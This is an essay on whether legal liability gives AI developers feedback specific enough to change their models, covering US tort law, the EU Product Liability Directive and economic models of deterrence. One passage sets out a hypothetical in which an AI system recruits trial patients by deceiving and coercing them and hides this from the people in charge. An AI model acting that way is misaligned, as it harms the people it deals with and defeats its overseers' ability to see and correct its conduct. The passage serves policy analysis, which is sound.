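# Whether legal liability gives AI developers feedback precise enough to change how their systems behave

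## How liability reaches an AI developer, and what useful feedback would look like

Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to pay for harm done to someone else. It compensates the injured person and gives companies a reason to be careful, since a company that has to pay for accidents will usually spend something to avoid them. People have begun to sue the companies that build AI systems, and how much those suits can improve safety is an open question. The answer depends partly on whether the sums are large enough to motivate developers, and partly on whether developers can work out which behavior of their systems caused the harm and what to change.

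In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a chatbot early in a long conversation that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Twenty messages later she asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and the chatbot answers that a normal dose is fine. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. Her lawyer writes to the developer. The model may never have learned that the drugs interact, or it may have lost track of her earlier message. Its training may have rewarded short, reassuring answers. Another company may have built a health app on the model and instructed it to keep answers brief. These faults need different fixes, but the hospital bill would be the same for all of them, so the developer can't tell from it what to change.

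### How a claim works

The woman's claim would fall under tort law, which covers injuries that people cause each other outside any contract. In the United States and other common-law countries, judges make most of this law case by case. The default rule is negligence, under which the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that this duty applies to nearly every risky activity without legislation, so AI developers already face it. To decide what reasonable care would have been, courts look at precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and common industry practice. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took all due care. Courts impose that rule on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and rarely add new ones.

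Product liability is a special set of rules for those who make and sell defective products. American courts recognize three kinds of defect, as the legal scholar Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, and liability for it is strict. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A design defect is in the blueprint, so every unit has it. Most courts weigh the risks of the design against its usefulness, and some require the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the danger. A warning defect is a failure to alert buyers to a risk that isn't obvious, and courts judge it by a reasonableness test.

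Every user of a given model gets the same model, so most complaints about chatbots will probably concern design or warnings. Developers can learn a fair amount from such complaints, because a plaintiff who has to describe a safer design has to propose something like a repair. In the warfarin case, the repair might be to have the system search the conversation for medicines before it answers a question about drugs.

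Few claims reach a verdict. The plaintiff starts by filing a complaint setting out the alleged facts. In the next stage, discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The two sides can settle at any point, which means the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the claim, often with a promise of confidentiality. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable claims settle, and that the others can take several years, sometimes decades, to go from filing to final judgment. The defendant may have a liability insurer, which pays damages and legal costs in return for a regular premium. A liability regime consists of the rules on who pays and the courts, settlements and insurance that carry them out.

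### What the developer receives

A liability regime can send a developer three things, and people who argue about whether lawsuits "send a signal" often mean different ones.

The first is the case record, the facts a lawsuit brings out through the complaint, chat logs, internal documents and testimony. In the warfarin case it would include the whole conversation, and discovery might add an email in which an engineer reported the same failure months earlier. The second is a legal standard, which is what a court or a statute required of the defendant. A judge might hold that a chatbot offering advice on medicines has to take account of what the user has already said about her own medicines. The third is the price of harm, which is what the developer pays in damages, settlements, legal fees and higher premiums as a result of the harm.

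Developers often get the price, the record and the standard separately. A settlement produces a price and perhaps part of a record, but no standard. A published appeal judgment gives every developer a standard, including those nobody has sued, but the most useful documents may stay under seal. An insurance premium provides only a price, unless the insurer explains how it calculated it.

Sharkey mainly hopes that product liability will play an "information-forcing" role, and she takes pharmaceuticals as her model. Trials before approval can't reveal how a drug will act in a large and varied population. The prospect of lawsuits pushes manufacturers to keep testing and monitoring after launch. They bring what they find to the Food and Drug Administration, which can then impose new requirements. Sharkey expects the same loop to work for AI. In the drug example, much of the information comes from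 monitoring that manufacturers do because they might be sued, and comparatively little comes from any particular suit. If liability works this way, it could greatly improve a developer's knowledge even when the lawsuits themselves contain nothing new. The loop also depends on a regulator, and she describes AI as being in a transition period in which the rules that would complete the loop don't yet exist.

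Van der Merwe and colleagues defend the legal standard by arguing that courts can make "fine-grained determinations about adequate care" after a harm, whereas a regulator has to anticipate the technology. That is an advantage when the technology changes quickly. But a court can find that the care in one case was inadequate without specifying what would have been adequate, especially when a jury returns a verdict without giving reasons.

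How useful any of this is to the people who build the system depends on four properties.

Lag is the time between a harmful behavior and the moment the developer receives usable information about it. The woman's chat log could arrive within weeks, attached to her lawyer's letter. A final judgment could take years, and by then the developer may have retired the model.

Specificity is how narrowly a signal identifies the behavior or design choice that should change. The log is specific, but a settlement of, say, $300,000 is not, because a dozen different faults could have led to the same sum.

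Coverage is the share of actual harms that produce any signal. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never discover that AI was involved. Harms spread across many people and places are hard to litigate, and damage to elections or public information doesn't easily count as an injury that someone can sue over.

Accuracy is how often a signal points to real fault rather than blameless conduct. A complaint is one side's account, and the woman may have bled for a reason unrelated to the ibuprofen.

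A signal can do well on one of these and badly on another, often for the same reason. A complaint comes early and in detail because nobody has tested it yet. A judgment after trial deserves more trust because both sides have contested the evidence, but that takes time. When an insurer averages the cost of many claims, a single unjust verdict has less effect, but so do the details of each claim.

### What a developer can change

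A developer that has learned something from a claim has roughly five places to act on it.

- Training data and rewards. The developer can add examples of questions about drug interactions, or change which answers the training process reinforces. This reaches deepest into the model and can also alter behavior that nobody meant to touch.
- System instructions, the standing text that a developer or a customer puts in front of every conversation. A line telling the model to ask about current medicines takes minutes to write.
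- Filters, which are separate programs that check messages on the way in or out and block some of them.
- Product features around the model, such as age checks, limits on the length of a conversation, or a button that connects the user to a pharmacist.
- Access. The developer can close the system to minors, refuse certain business customers, or withdraw it altogether.

Whether liability gives a developer precise enough feedback depends on which of these the developer is deciding about. Someone who writes filters can act on a single chat log by adding a rule for the two drugs it mentions, though that rule won't help the next user, who asks about naproxen. Someone who adjusts training needs to know whether the log belongs to a wider pattern, such as the model tending to lose health information from early in a conversation, and it might take a few hundred logs to show that. A manager deciding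 whether to keep selling to health apps could act on a price without any case record, provided health apps have their own price and not one figure for the whole company. A ruling that the company should have checked its users' ages would give the product team a precise instruction but would be of little use to the people who choose training data.

The feedback may also reach the wrong party. If the fault lay in the health app's instructions to keep answers brief, the model's developer may learn a lot about a choice it didn't make.

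### The law in the United States

As of December 2026, injured Americans still rely mainly on state tort law, which judges have developed over a long period and which varies by state. Negligence law applies to AI developers, but it is less clear whether product liability does. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product. The most common answer seemed to be that it doesn't unless it comes inside a physical object. They thought it quite possible that courts in some states would classify AI systems as products anyway. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go forward in the Garcia case.

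The doubt goes back to an old distinction between products and services. Courts didn't want to apply strict liability to physicians, accountants or architects, whose work consists of judgment, and they tended to use tangibility as a rough test for telling products from services. A chatbot that gives medical advice is hard to classify as either. Sharkey would drop the formal test and let claims proceed where a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. That argument is persuasive as policy, but a court that takes the older distinction seriously could still disagree.

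Classifying a claim as negligence or product liability affects the information the case produces as well as the odds of winning. In a negligence case, the parties argue about the developer's conduct, including what it tested, what its staff knew, and how its precautions compared with those of competitors. In a product liability case, they argue about the system itself and how else the developer could have built it. Sharkey considers this a strength of product liability, because outsiders find it hard to see developers' internal practices. The two approaches still overlap, because the usual test for design defects uses much of the same reasoning as negligence.

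In both kinds of case, a defendant generally doesn't pay for injuries it couldn't foresee, but courts can disagree about what was foreseeable. If a criminal misuses a model, one state's courts may hold the developer liable for weak safeguards while another's dismiss the suit, much as state courts have split over the liability of gun manufacturers. A developer that sells nationwide could then face conflicting legal standards.

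Responsibility can also extend along the supply chain. Sharkey points to *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that the maker of a "bare metal" turbine could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos in parts that others added later. She reads the case as a warning to AI developers who hope to disclaim responsibility for what customers build on their models. Applied to the health app, the same reasoning would give the model's developer a reason to monitor what its customers do.

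### The law in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and makes software a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. An AI provider counts as a manufacturer. The claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court considers foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior, it remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

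Under the Directive, information doesn't count as a product, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) give the content of media files and e-books as examples. The Directive doesn't settle whether a chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen is faulty software or just wrong information. There's a decent argument that text a program composes for one user is part of how the program runs, unlike the fixed content of an e-book, but courts will have to decide.

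The rules on evidence matter most for feedback. Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying that evidence. A developer might, for instance, have to count the conversations in which its model ignored a medicine the user had mentioned, a count it might never have run before. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes this as a significant change in countries where discovery has been limited, and notes that messages from in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states. Judges can restrict access to trade secrets, so a competitor whose model has the same flaw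 may learn nothing from the disclosure.

The Directive also helps claimants when a product is so complicated that proving a defect or a causal link would be excessively difficult. They need to show only that the defect or link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The European Parliament and Council wrote this rule with AI in mind, and a claimant doesn't have to explain the system's inner workings. This should improve coverage, because some claims that would have failed for lack of proof will now succeed. It could also reduce specificity, since a developer can lose without anyone having established what was wrong with its model. But the developer may rebut the presumption, which gives it a strong reason to investigate. A different presumption provides much more specific feedback. It applies when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, for example by lacking a legally required logging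 function, so the developer knows exactly what it left out.

An injured person has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A manufacturer stays liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by a lack of updates needed for safety, for as long as the product remains under its control, which a cloud chatbot nearly always does. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective, which removes one reason to delay a repair. Manufacturers have a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge, so they may owe nothing for the most novel failures.

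Member states must also publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database. Developers who have never faced a claim will be able to use it to read the standards that courts have applied. The database won't include settlements or first-instance judgments that nobody appealed.

The new rules cover only products that first reach the market, or enter service, on or after 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the original wording, which said "after 9 December". Older products stay under the 1985 law. An existing chatbot may still come under the new rules if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it, because that counts as putting a new product on the market.

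A directive takes effect through national laws, and many of those are late. When Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three Reed Smith lawyers, reviewed progress in September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed a law, on 8 October, which was published in the federal gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria's justice ministry had a draft out for consultation until 12 November, but there was still no government bill on 4 December. The national laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the test for difficult proof, which would arguably make the presumption easier to invoke, and Finland allows no defense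 for undiscoverable defects. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), the law firm Wolf Theiss expects that court decisions will take some time to clarify the rules, since they apply only to new products.

The Directive compensates natural persons only for death, bodily or medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability under it. A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have given people who have to prove fault under national law access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption of causation. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026)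 describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act, while the centre-right said that Europe needs less regulation and that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. For now, if a hiring system rejects a woman because of her age, she has to sue under other laws, with whatever access to the developer's records those laws allow.

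## What economic theory says a liability signal must contain

Economists have studied accident law since about 1970, and their central result suggests that developers may not need detailed feedback from lawsuits. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will choose the right precautions even if nobody explains what went wrong, as long as it is charged the correct amount. This result depends on several assumptions, most of which are harder to satisfy with AI.

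### Why a correct price could be enough

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) starts with a company deciding how much to spend on care. If it spends x, an accident happens with probability p(x) and does harm h. Each extra dollar of care makes an accident less likely, but by less than the dollar before. Society bears the cost of both care and accidents, so the best choice of x minimizes x + p(x)h. At that point, one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, or −p′(x)h = 1.

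Under strict liability, the company pays x for care and pays for the harm, h, whenever it causes an accident, which happens with probability p(x). Its expected costs are x + p(x)h, the same as society's. So a company that wants only to minimize its own costs will choose the level of care that also minimizes society's.

For the warfarin chatbot, suppose each injury does $100,000 of harm and the developer can spend up to $4 million a year checking for drug interactions.

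| Spending on care | Injuries a year | Harm to users | Spending plus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 100 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| $1 million | 60 | $6.0 million | $7.0 million |
| $2 million | 40 | $4.0 million | $6.0 million |
| $3 million | 32 | $3.2 million | $6.2 million |
| $4 million | 28 | $2.8 million | $6.8 million |

The second million dollars spent on safety prevents $2 million of harm, and the third prevents only $800,000. A developer that pays for every injury will therefore stop spending at $2 million.

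A negligence rule can produce the same outcome, but the court has to set the required level of care. If the court sets it at $2 million, the developer will comply, because it then owes its users nothing, whereas spending $1 million would leave it paying $7 million in all for care and injuries. The developer will also comply if the court wrongly sets the level at $3 million, because spending $2 million and paying for the injuries would cost it $6 million. If the court sets the level at $1 million, the developer will spend only that, and 20 people a year will suffer injuries that were worth preventing.

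Shavell points out that a court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also observe how much care the defendant took and calculate how much would have been best, which generally means knowing p(x). The negligence standard therefore leaves out any precaution that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Under strict liability, the driver still has a reason to check it, because he pays for the accidents that follow when he doesn't. The proof also works when care has many components, as it does in training a model. No court is likely to rule on the exact mix of examples in a training run, but a developer that pays for all harm would still want to get the mix right.

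In Shavell's model, if courts set the negligence standard correctly, every company meets it and no court finds anyone negligent. Companies would then learn only from the standard itself. Under strict liability, they would keep paying damages for the accidents they cause, including those that weren't worth preventing.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for applying this theory to AI. He says developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, and he would make them bear it. In an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he compares developers to drivers. A driver who must pay for hitting someone has a reason both to avoid texting at the wheel and to skip unnecessary trips.

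Weil argues that regulators can't write rules that would ensure safety, because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Regulators also understand the technology less well than the companies do. Negligence liability would push developers only to adopt well-established precautions, while strict liability would also give them a reason to look for new ones. Weil adds that developers need to expect liability, and that actual awards of damages matter less. If that's right, a developer would act on its own forecast before anyone sued, so it would hardly matter that judgments come late and contain little information about the model.

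This is the best argument that fine-grained feedback is unnecessary, and much of it is convincing. But the developer in the table also needs to know whether a check for drug interactions would prevent 40 injuries or four, which a bill of $100,000 per injury doesn't reveal. Shavell's model assumes that the company already knows p(x), so it can't show that the company would learn p(x) from being sued. Weil's argument works only if developers learn p(x) themselves, by testing and monitoring their systems. The price must also be roughly right, or they will look for the wrong things.

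### Victims who never recover

The price can be too low because many victims never sue, or sue and get nothing. If only a share q of victims recover, the developer expects to pay q × p(x)h, and it will spend too little on care. With q at 2%, the developer in the table would expect to pay $200,000 a year in damages if it took no care, so it wouldn't spend $1 million to reduce that amount.

The textbook remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the chance that the developer has to pay for an injury. If q is 2%, the multiplier is 50, and someone who suffered $100,000 of harm would collect $5 million. The developer would pay that amount for one injury in 50, so its expected payment per injury would be $100,000. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this formula the conventional wisdom but finds that it generally isn't optimal in two of the legal regimes he compares. The best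 penalty is the same as the formula's or lower in one regime, and could be higher or lower in the other.

With AI, q probably also varies a great deal from one kind of failure to another. A woman who bleeds after taking ibuprofen can look up what the chatbot told her that morning. A man who puts off seeing a doctor about a mole because a chatbot reassured him may not think of the chatbot when he is diagnosed with cancer two years later. Suppose 10% of people in her position recover damages, and 0.1% of people in his. The correct multipliers are then 10 and 1,000. If a court applied 50 to both, the developer would pay five times the harm from drug interactions and a twentieth of the harm from missed cancers, and it would assign its engineers to the wrong problem. To avoid this, somebody would have to estimate how many victims of each kind of failure recover damages, which is the kind of detailed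 information that a price was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Harms too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the value of its assets. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it couldn't pay the damages it might owe. The largest harms that people fear from AI would exceed any developer's assets.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical developer worth $5 billion that could cause a catastrophe doing $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns below show what each would cost, calculated from his figures, if strict liability applied and the developer lost everything in a catastrophe.

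| Safety program | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.40 billion |

The developer picks the basic program, though society would be far better off with the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better here, because a careful developer can hope to persuade a jury that it took reasonable care and so keep its assets. This is true only for precautions that cost less than the developer stands to lose. With the basic program in place, it expects to lose $50 million to a catastrophe, so no further precaution can save it more than that. It would pay an extra $40 million for the advanced program if it felt sure that this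 would satisfy a jury, but it wouldn't pay an extra $190 million for the comprehensive one, whatever the jury thought.

Liability may even make a struggling company more dangerous. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused an enormous harm and is waiting for the judgment. With little left to lose, it may gamble on a risky new system in the hope of earning enough to survive. The policy writer Dean Ball suspects in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, 2025) that when the costs are this extreme, managers tend to ignore the risk rather than weigh it.

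Weil accepts that damages can't be collected after a catastrophe, so he proposes collecting them after a near miss. In his example, an AI system recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from the people in charge. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the patients, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

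Weil concedes that American law is an obstacle, because courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are a high multiple of the actual harm (here, 200 times). He also concedes that the scheme fails if near misses are unlikely. If there is only a one-in-ten chance (q = 0.1) that a dangerous system will first fail visibly and cause harm the developer can afford to pay for, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The award would have to be multiplied by 1/q, or ten, to cover the full risk.

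The proposal also gives up the main advantage of strict liability, which is that courts only have to observe the harm. A jury would have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen, and if it said 0.4% when the truth was 0.2%, the developer would pay an extra $2 billion. Weil replies that a regulator would have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, but earlier and with less evidence. That's a fair reply, so the difficulty isn't a reason to prefer regulation. But a developer that has to pay such damages learns mostly what a jury believes about the risk.

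### Costs that care can't reduce

A higher price of harm can also lower investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. In the basic version, only the businesses pay for accidents, but the provider still invests in safety because the businesses will pay higher fees for a safer model.

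Tsoy then makes the provider liable too. Each unit of sales now costs it a fixed amount, a_p, plus an amount that shrinks as the companies do more safety training, which starts from b_p. The corresponding costs for the businesses are a (which also includes their ordinary production costs) and b, and running the model costs w. If the most that any customer would pay is set at 1, safety investment rises and falls with the product

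(1 − a − a_p − w) × (b + b_p).

The first bracket is the margin left after the costs that safety training can't reduce. A larger a_p shrinks this margin, so the companies sell less and gain less from making each sale safer. The second bracket is the cost that training can reduce, so a larger b_p gives the companies more reason to invest. If the margin is 0.5 and b is 0.01, their product is 0.005. A new liability with a_p of 0.05 and b_p of 0.005 raises the product by 35%. One with a_p of 0.2 and b_p of 0.002 lowers it by 28%, even though the companies pay more for accidents.

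A developer that pays for injuries it could have prevented will try harder to prevent them. If it pays for injuries that no precaution would have avoided, or that its model didn't cause, the payments work like a tax on selling the model. If courts often hold the wrong company liable, they could therefore reduce spending on safety while raising the total that developers pay.

Tsoy also considers a regulator that divides existing liability between the provider and the businesses without adding any. Investment doesn't change, and everyone ends up with the same profits as before because the provider raises its fees to cover its share. If that held in practice, it would matter less whether a court held the model's developer or the health app liable in the warfarin case. But the result assumes that the two companies bargain over safety work as well as fees, and that they know how much each additional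 training example reduces accidents. Tsoy's analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks.

### When nobody knows the standard

Under negligence, the developer needs to know what a court will count as reasonable care. With a new technology it can only guess, and this uncertainty can lead it to spend too much or too little on precautions. In the drug interaction example, suppose the developer thinks a court would find it negligent with 90% probability if it spends $1 million, 50% if it spends $2 million, 10% if it spends $3 million, and not at all if it spends $4 million. It will spend $3 million, which is more than the best amount, because the third million cuts its chance of losing from 50% to 10%. Now suppose verdicts depend little on how careful the developer was, and the probability falls only from 40% with no spending to 35%, 30%, 25% and 20% with each additional million. It will spend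 $1 million, which is less than the best amount, because it often escapes liability when it has been careless and spending more lowers its chance of losing only slightly.

The legal scholar Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee worked out in the 1980s that mild legal uncertainty tends to make people take too much care, while severe uncertainty tends to make them take too little. A court can therefore distort what developers do even if its verdicts are right on average.

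Ball thinks American liability is close to a lottery. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), he describes a groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. The Environmental Protection Agency rates the chemical as an unlikely carcinogen, but a San Francisco jury awarded the man $289 million, which appeals cut to $21 million. Some 154,000 other suits followed and have cost the manufacturer more than $10 billion. Ball makes the case sound more one-sided than it was, since the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Still, twelve laypeople had to settle a question on which experts disagreed, and Ball expects the same with AI. In a reply to a Hyperdimensional reader, he calls the question of whether a car's design contributed to a crash "extremely nebulous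 and hard to adjudicate", and says judges and juries have proved poorly suited to such technical decisions.

Ball would prefer companies to agree on a price in advance. AI systems acting for each side could negotiate a contract for every commercial use, with stricter terms for a hospital than for a florist, and in return the developer would be shielded from tort claims. Developers would then have a separate price for each kind of use, which courts rarely provide. This arrangement would work less well for people who never signed a contract, although Ball would have the contracts provide for them too.

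Other scholars have more faith in courts. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that ordinary tests, such as whether the defendant behaved reasonably or the design was defective, can deal with most of the supposed "black-box" obstacles. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that a court doesn't need neuroscience to decide whether a driver was careless. In cases about car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the overall rate of deaths, and they could treat AI developers the same way.

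These are good reasons to think that courts can reach sensible verdicts. But a court that relies on accident rates and company policies will mostly produce a general standard, such as "you should have tested this more before release". The developer may accept the verdict as just and still not know which part of training to change.

The same limit appears in a dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan about failures that nobody knows how to prevent. Weil thinks negligence law doesn't cover these failures, because a court can't identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the decision to release the model negligent, just as American courts have held that a drug company may be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's behavior was impossible to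 predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan's legal argument seems stronger, but the resulting standard would mainly help a manager decide whether to release a model. It would be of little use to someone trying to repair one.

Negligence has one clear advantage for feedback. A plaintiff who must prove fault has a reason to investigate a company's safety procedures, internal debates and rejected precautions, and what she finds goes into the case record. Under strict liability, she can win without that evidence. Ramakrishnan takes this advantage seriously but would still let a jury infer negligence from a model's behavior alone when it is egregious, such as encouraging a teenager to kill himself. He expects plaintiffs would still investigate, because juries award more when they think the defendant behaved badly.

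The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared two ways of writing the law in 1992. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, for example that a chatbot must search the conversation for medicines before it answers a question about drugs. Courts decide most of the content of a standard, such as "take reasonable care", when they apply it. Rules take more work to write but are easier for everyone to apply, so they are worth writing for situations that come up often, while standards suit rare or varied ones. By this test, a rule suits drug interactions, since chatbots presumably get similar questions about them constantly, and a standard suits strange new failures.

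A standard can gradually become something like a rule as appeal courts decide cases. Some people conclude that it is too early for courts to do this. One of them is the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who argues that the norms of AI are still too unformed for existing tort law to be relied on. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) is a reply to Frazier.

### When to prefer regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; final version 1984) gives four considerations that should decide between liability and regulation: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they do, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

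AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favors liability. Administrative costs probably favor it too, at least for ordinary harms, because courts have to act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. The other two considerations favor regulation, and strongly so for catastrophic harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly give tort law an important but subsidiary role, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

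Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, shows that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while liability falls short because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay.

### Counting lawsuits

Suppose liability sets the right price, and a developer that wants to do the right thing has changed its model. Could the developer tell from the number of people who sue whether the change worked?

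Suppose people have one billion conversations a month with a chatbot, and one in ten million of them produces an answer that injures someone. That makes 100 injuries a month. If 2% of the victims sue, the developer receives two suits a month. If a new version gives such answers half as often, the developer receives one. The 2% is an assumption, though in medicine, too, only a small share of patients injured by negligence sue.

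Lawsuits like these arrive at random, so there will be none in some months and four or five in others. If they are independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Over T months with each version, the developer expects 2T suits from the old one and T from the new one. The difference between the two counts will average T, with a standard deviation of √(3T).

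By the usual 5% test, the developer can conclude that the versions differ once the gap exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. An average gap reaches that level when T = 1.96√(3T), or after about 12 months with each version. But the actual gap will be smaller than average about half the time, so after 12 months the developer has only an even chance of detecting a large, real improvement. For an 80% chance, it needs T = (1.96 + 0.84)√(3T), or about 24 months with each version. Even if it knew the old rate exactly, it would need about 13 months with the new version.

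By then the developer would almost certainly have replaced the model, probably more than once. The calculation also assumes that victims sue immediately, that no news report prompts a wave of suits in the meantime, and that the fix halves failures. A fix that reduced failures by a tenth would take much longer to detect.

The developer's own logs contain all 100 failures. If a new version cut failures from 100 a month to 50, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from those logs after running each version for about two weeks.

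This assumes that the developer can find the failures, which is hard when they are so rare. Suppose it uses an automatic filter that catches every failure but also flags one in a million harmless conversations, producing about 1,000 false alarms a month. The developer would then have to compare 1,100 flagged conversations with 1,050, and would need almost seven months to detect the difference. A small team could solve this problem by reading the flagged conversations. But a log contains only the bad answer, so the developer would need to hear from the woman or her lawyer to learn that she bled.

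Lawsuits are a poor way to measure how often a model fails, but a single complaint can be very useful because it may describe a failure that nobody at the company had thought to look for. The developer can then learn much more by checking its own records than by waiting for the next suit.

### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

All of this depends heavily on what developers find out for themselves, and Ramakrishnan's most troubling argument is that liability gives them a reason not to investigate.

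A company that tests its product carefully creates evidence, some of which may help it in court by showing that it took reasonable care. But the same documents can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused her injury, and can show that the company knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. A company may therefore prefer not to run a test, or not to follow up a worrying result. Lawyers know this pattern well from cases about toxic substances. In the counting example, the developer that searches its logs learns within weeks what it might take four years to learn from lawsuits, but the search also leaves a record in its files that its chatbot injures 100 people a month.

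Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products. Makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods can't choose ignorance, because regulators can demand tests and reports. AI developers face much less of this oversight. A few companies also have most of the expertise, so almost nobody else can discover what they decline to look for.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve the problem, even though the developer would pay regardless of fault. Juries would still award more for pain and suffering, and might add punitive damages, when they learned that the company had known about the danger. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging, since causation is nearly all that the plaintiff has left to prove. He imagines a developer deciding how to release a model that criminals could use for cyberattacks. If it runs the model on its own servers,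 its logs may show that an attacker used it. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing is riskier but carries less liability under this rule, whereas under negligence a jury might at least hold that choice against the developer.

Another reply is that AI companies care about more than money, and many of their employees joined because they worry about safety. Ramakrishnan grants that pure self-interest doesn't explain everything these companies do, but he thinks it unwise to assume they're much more selfless than other manufacturers.

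In Sharkey's account of pharmaceuticals, by contrast, the threat of lawsuits leads companies to keep monitoring their drugs. The two accounts can be reconciled, because drug companies also answer to the Food and Drug Administration, and a company that hides what it knows risks trouble with the agency as well as with juries. Liability may encourage companies to investigate risks where a regulator already makes it hard to stay ignorant of them, and discourage investigation elsewhere. The European Union's new disclosure rules also make staying ignorant less attractive.

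Ramakrishnan argues from incentives and does not measure how much testing AI developers have avoided. Developers seem unlikely to stop studying their logs, because they rely on them to improve their products. They are more likely to avoid counting particular injuries, or to route the work through lawyers so that plaintiffs can't obtain it.

He suggests several laws that might help. A developer that injured someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm, or if it hadn't hired competent, independent outsiders to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for the same omission. He also suggests penalizing a developer for lacking a concrete precaution that a comparable company already used, if the precaution might have prevented the catastrophe. Developers would then have an unusually specific standard, because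 they could learn what was expected by studying their competitors.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these would be enough. In 2024 he argued in a newspaper article that direct regulation of AI might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. He now thinks the law must require developers to investigate the risks they create and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

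## What happened to medical care when liability rules changed

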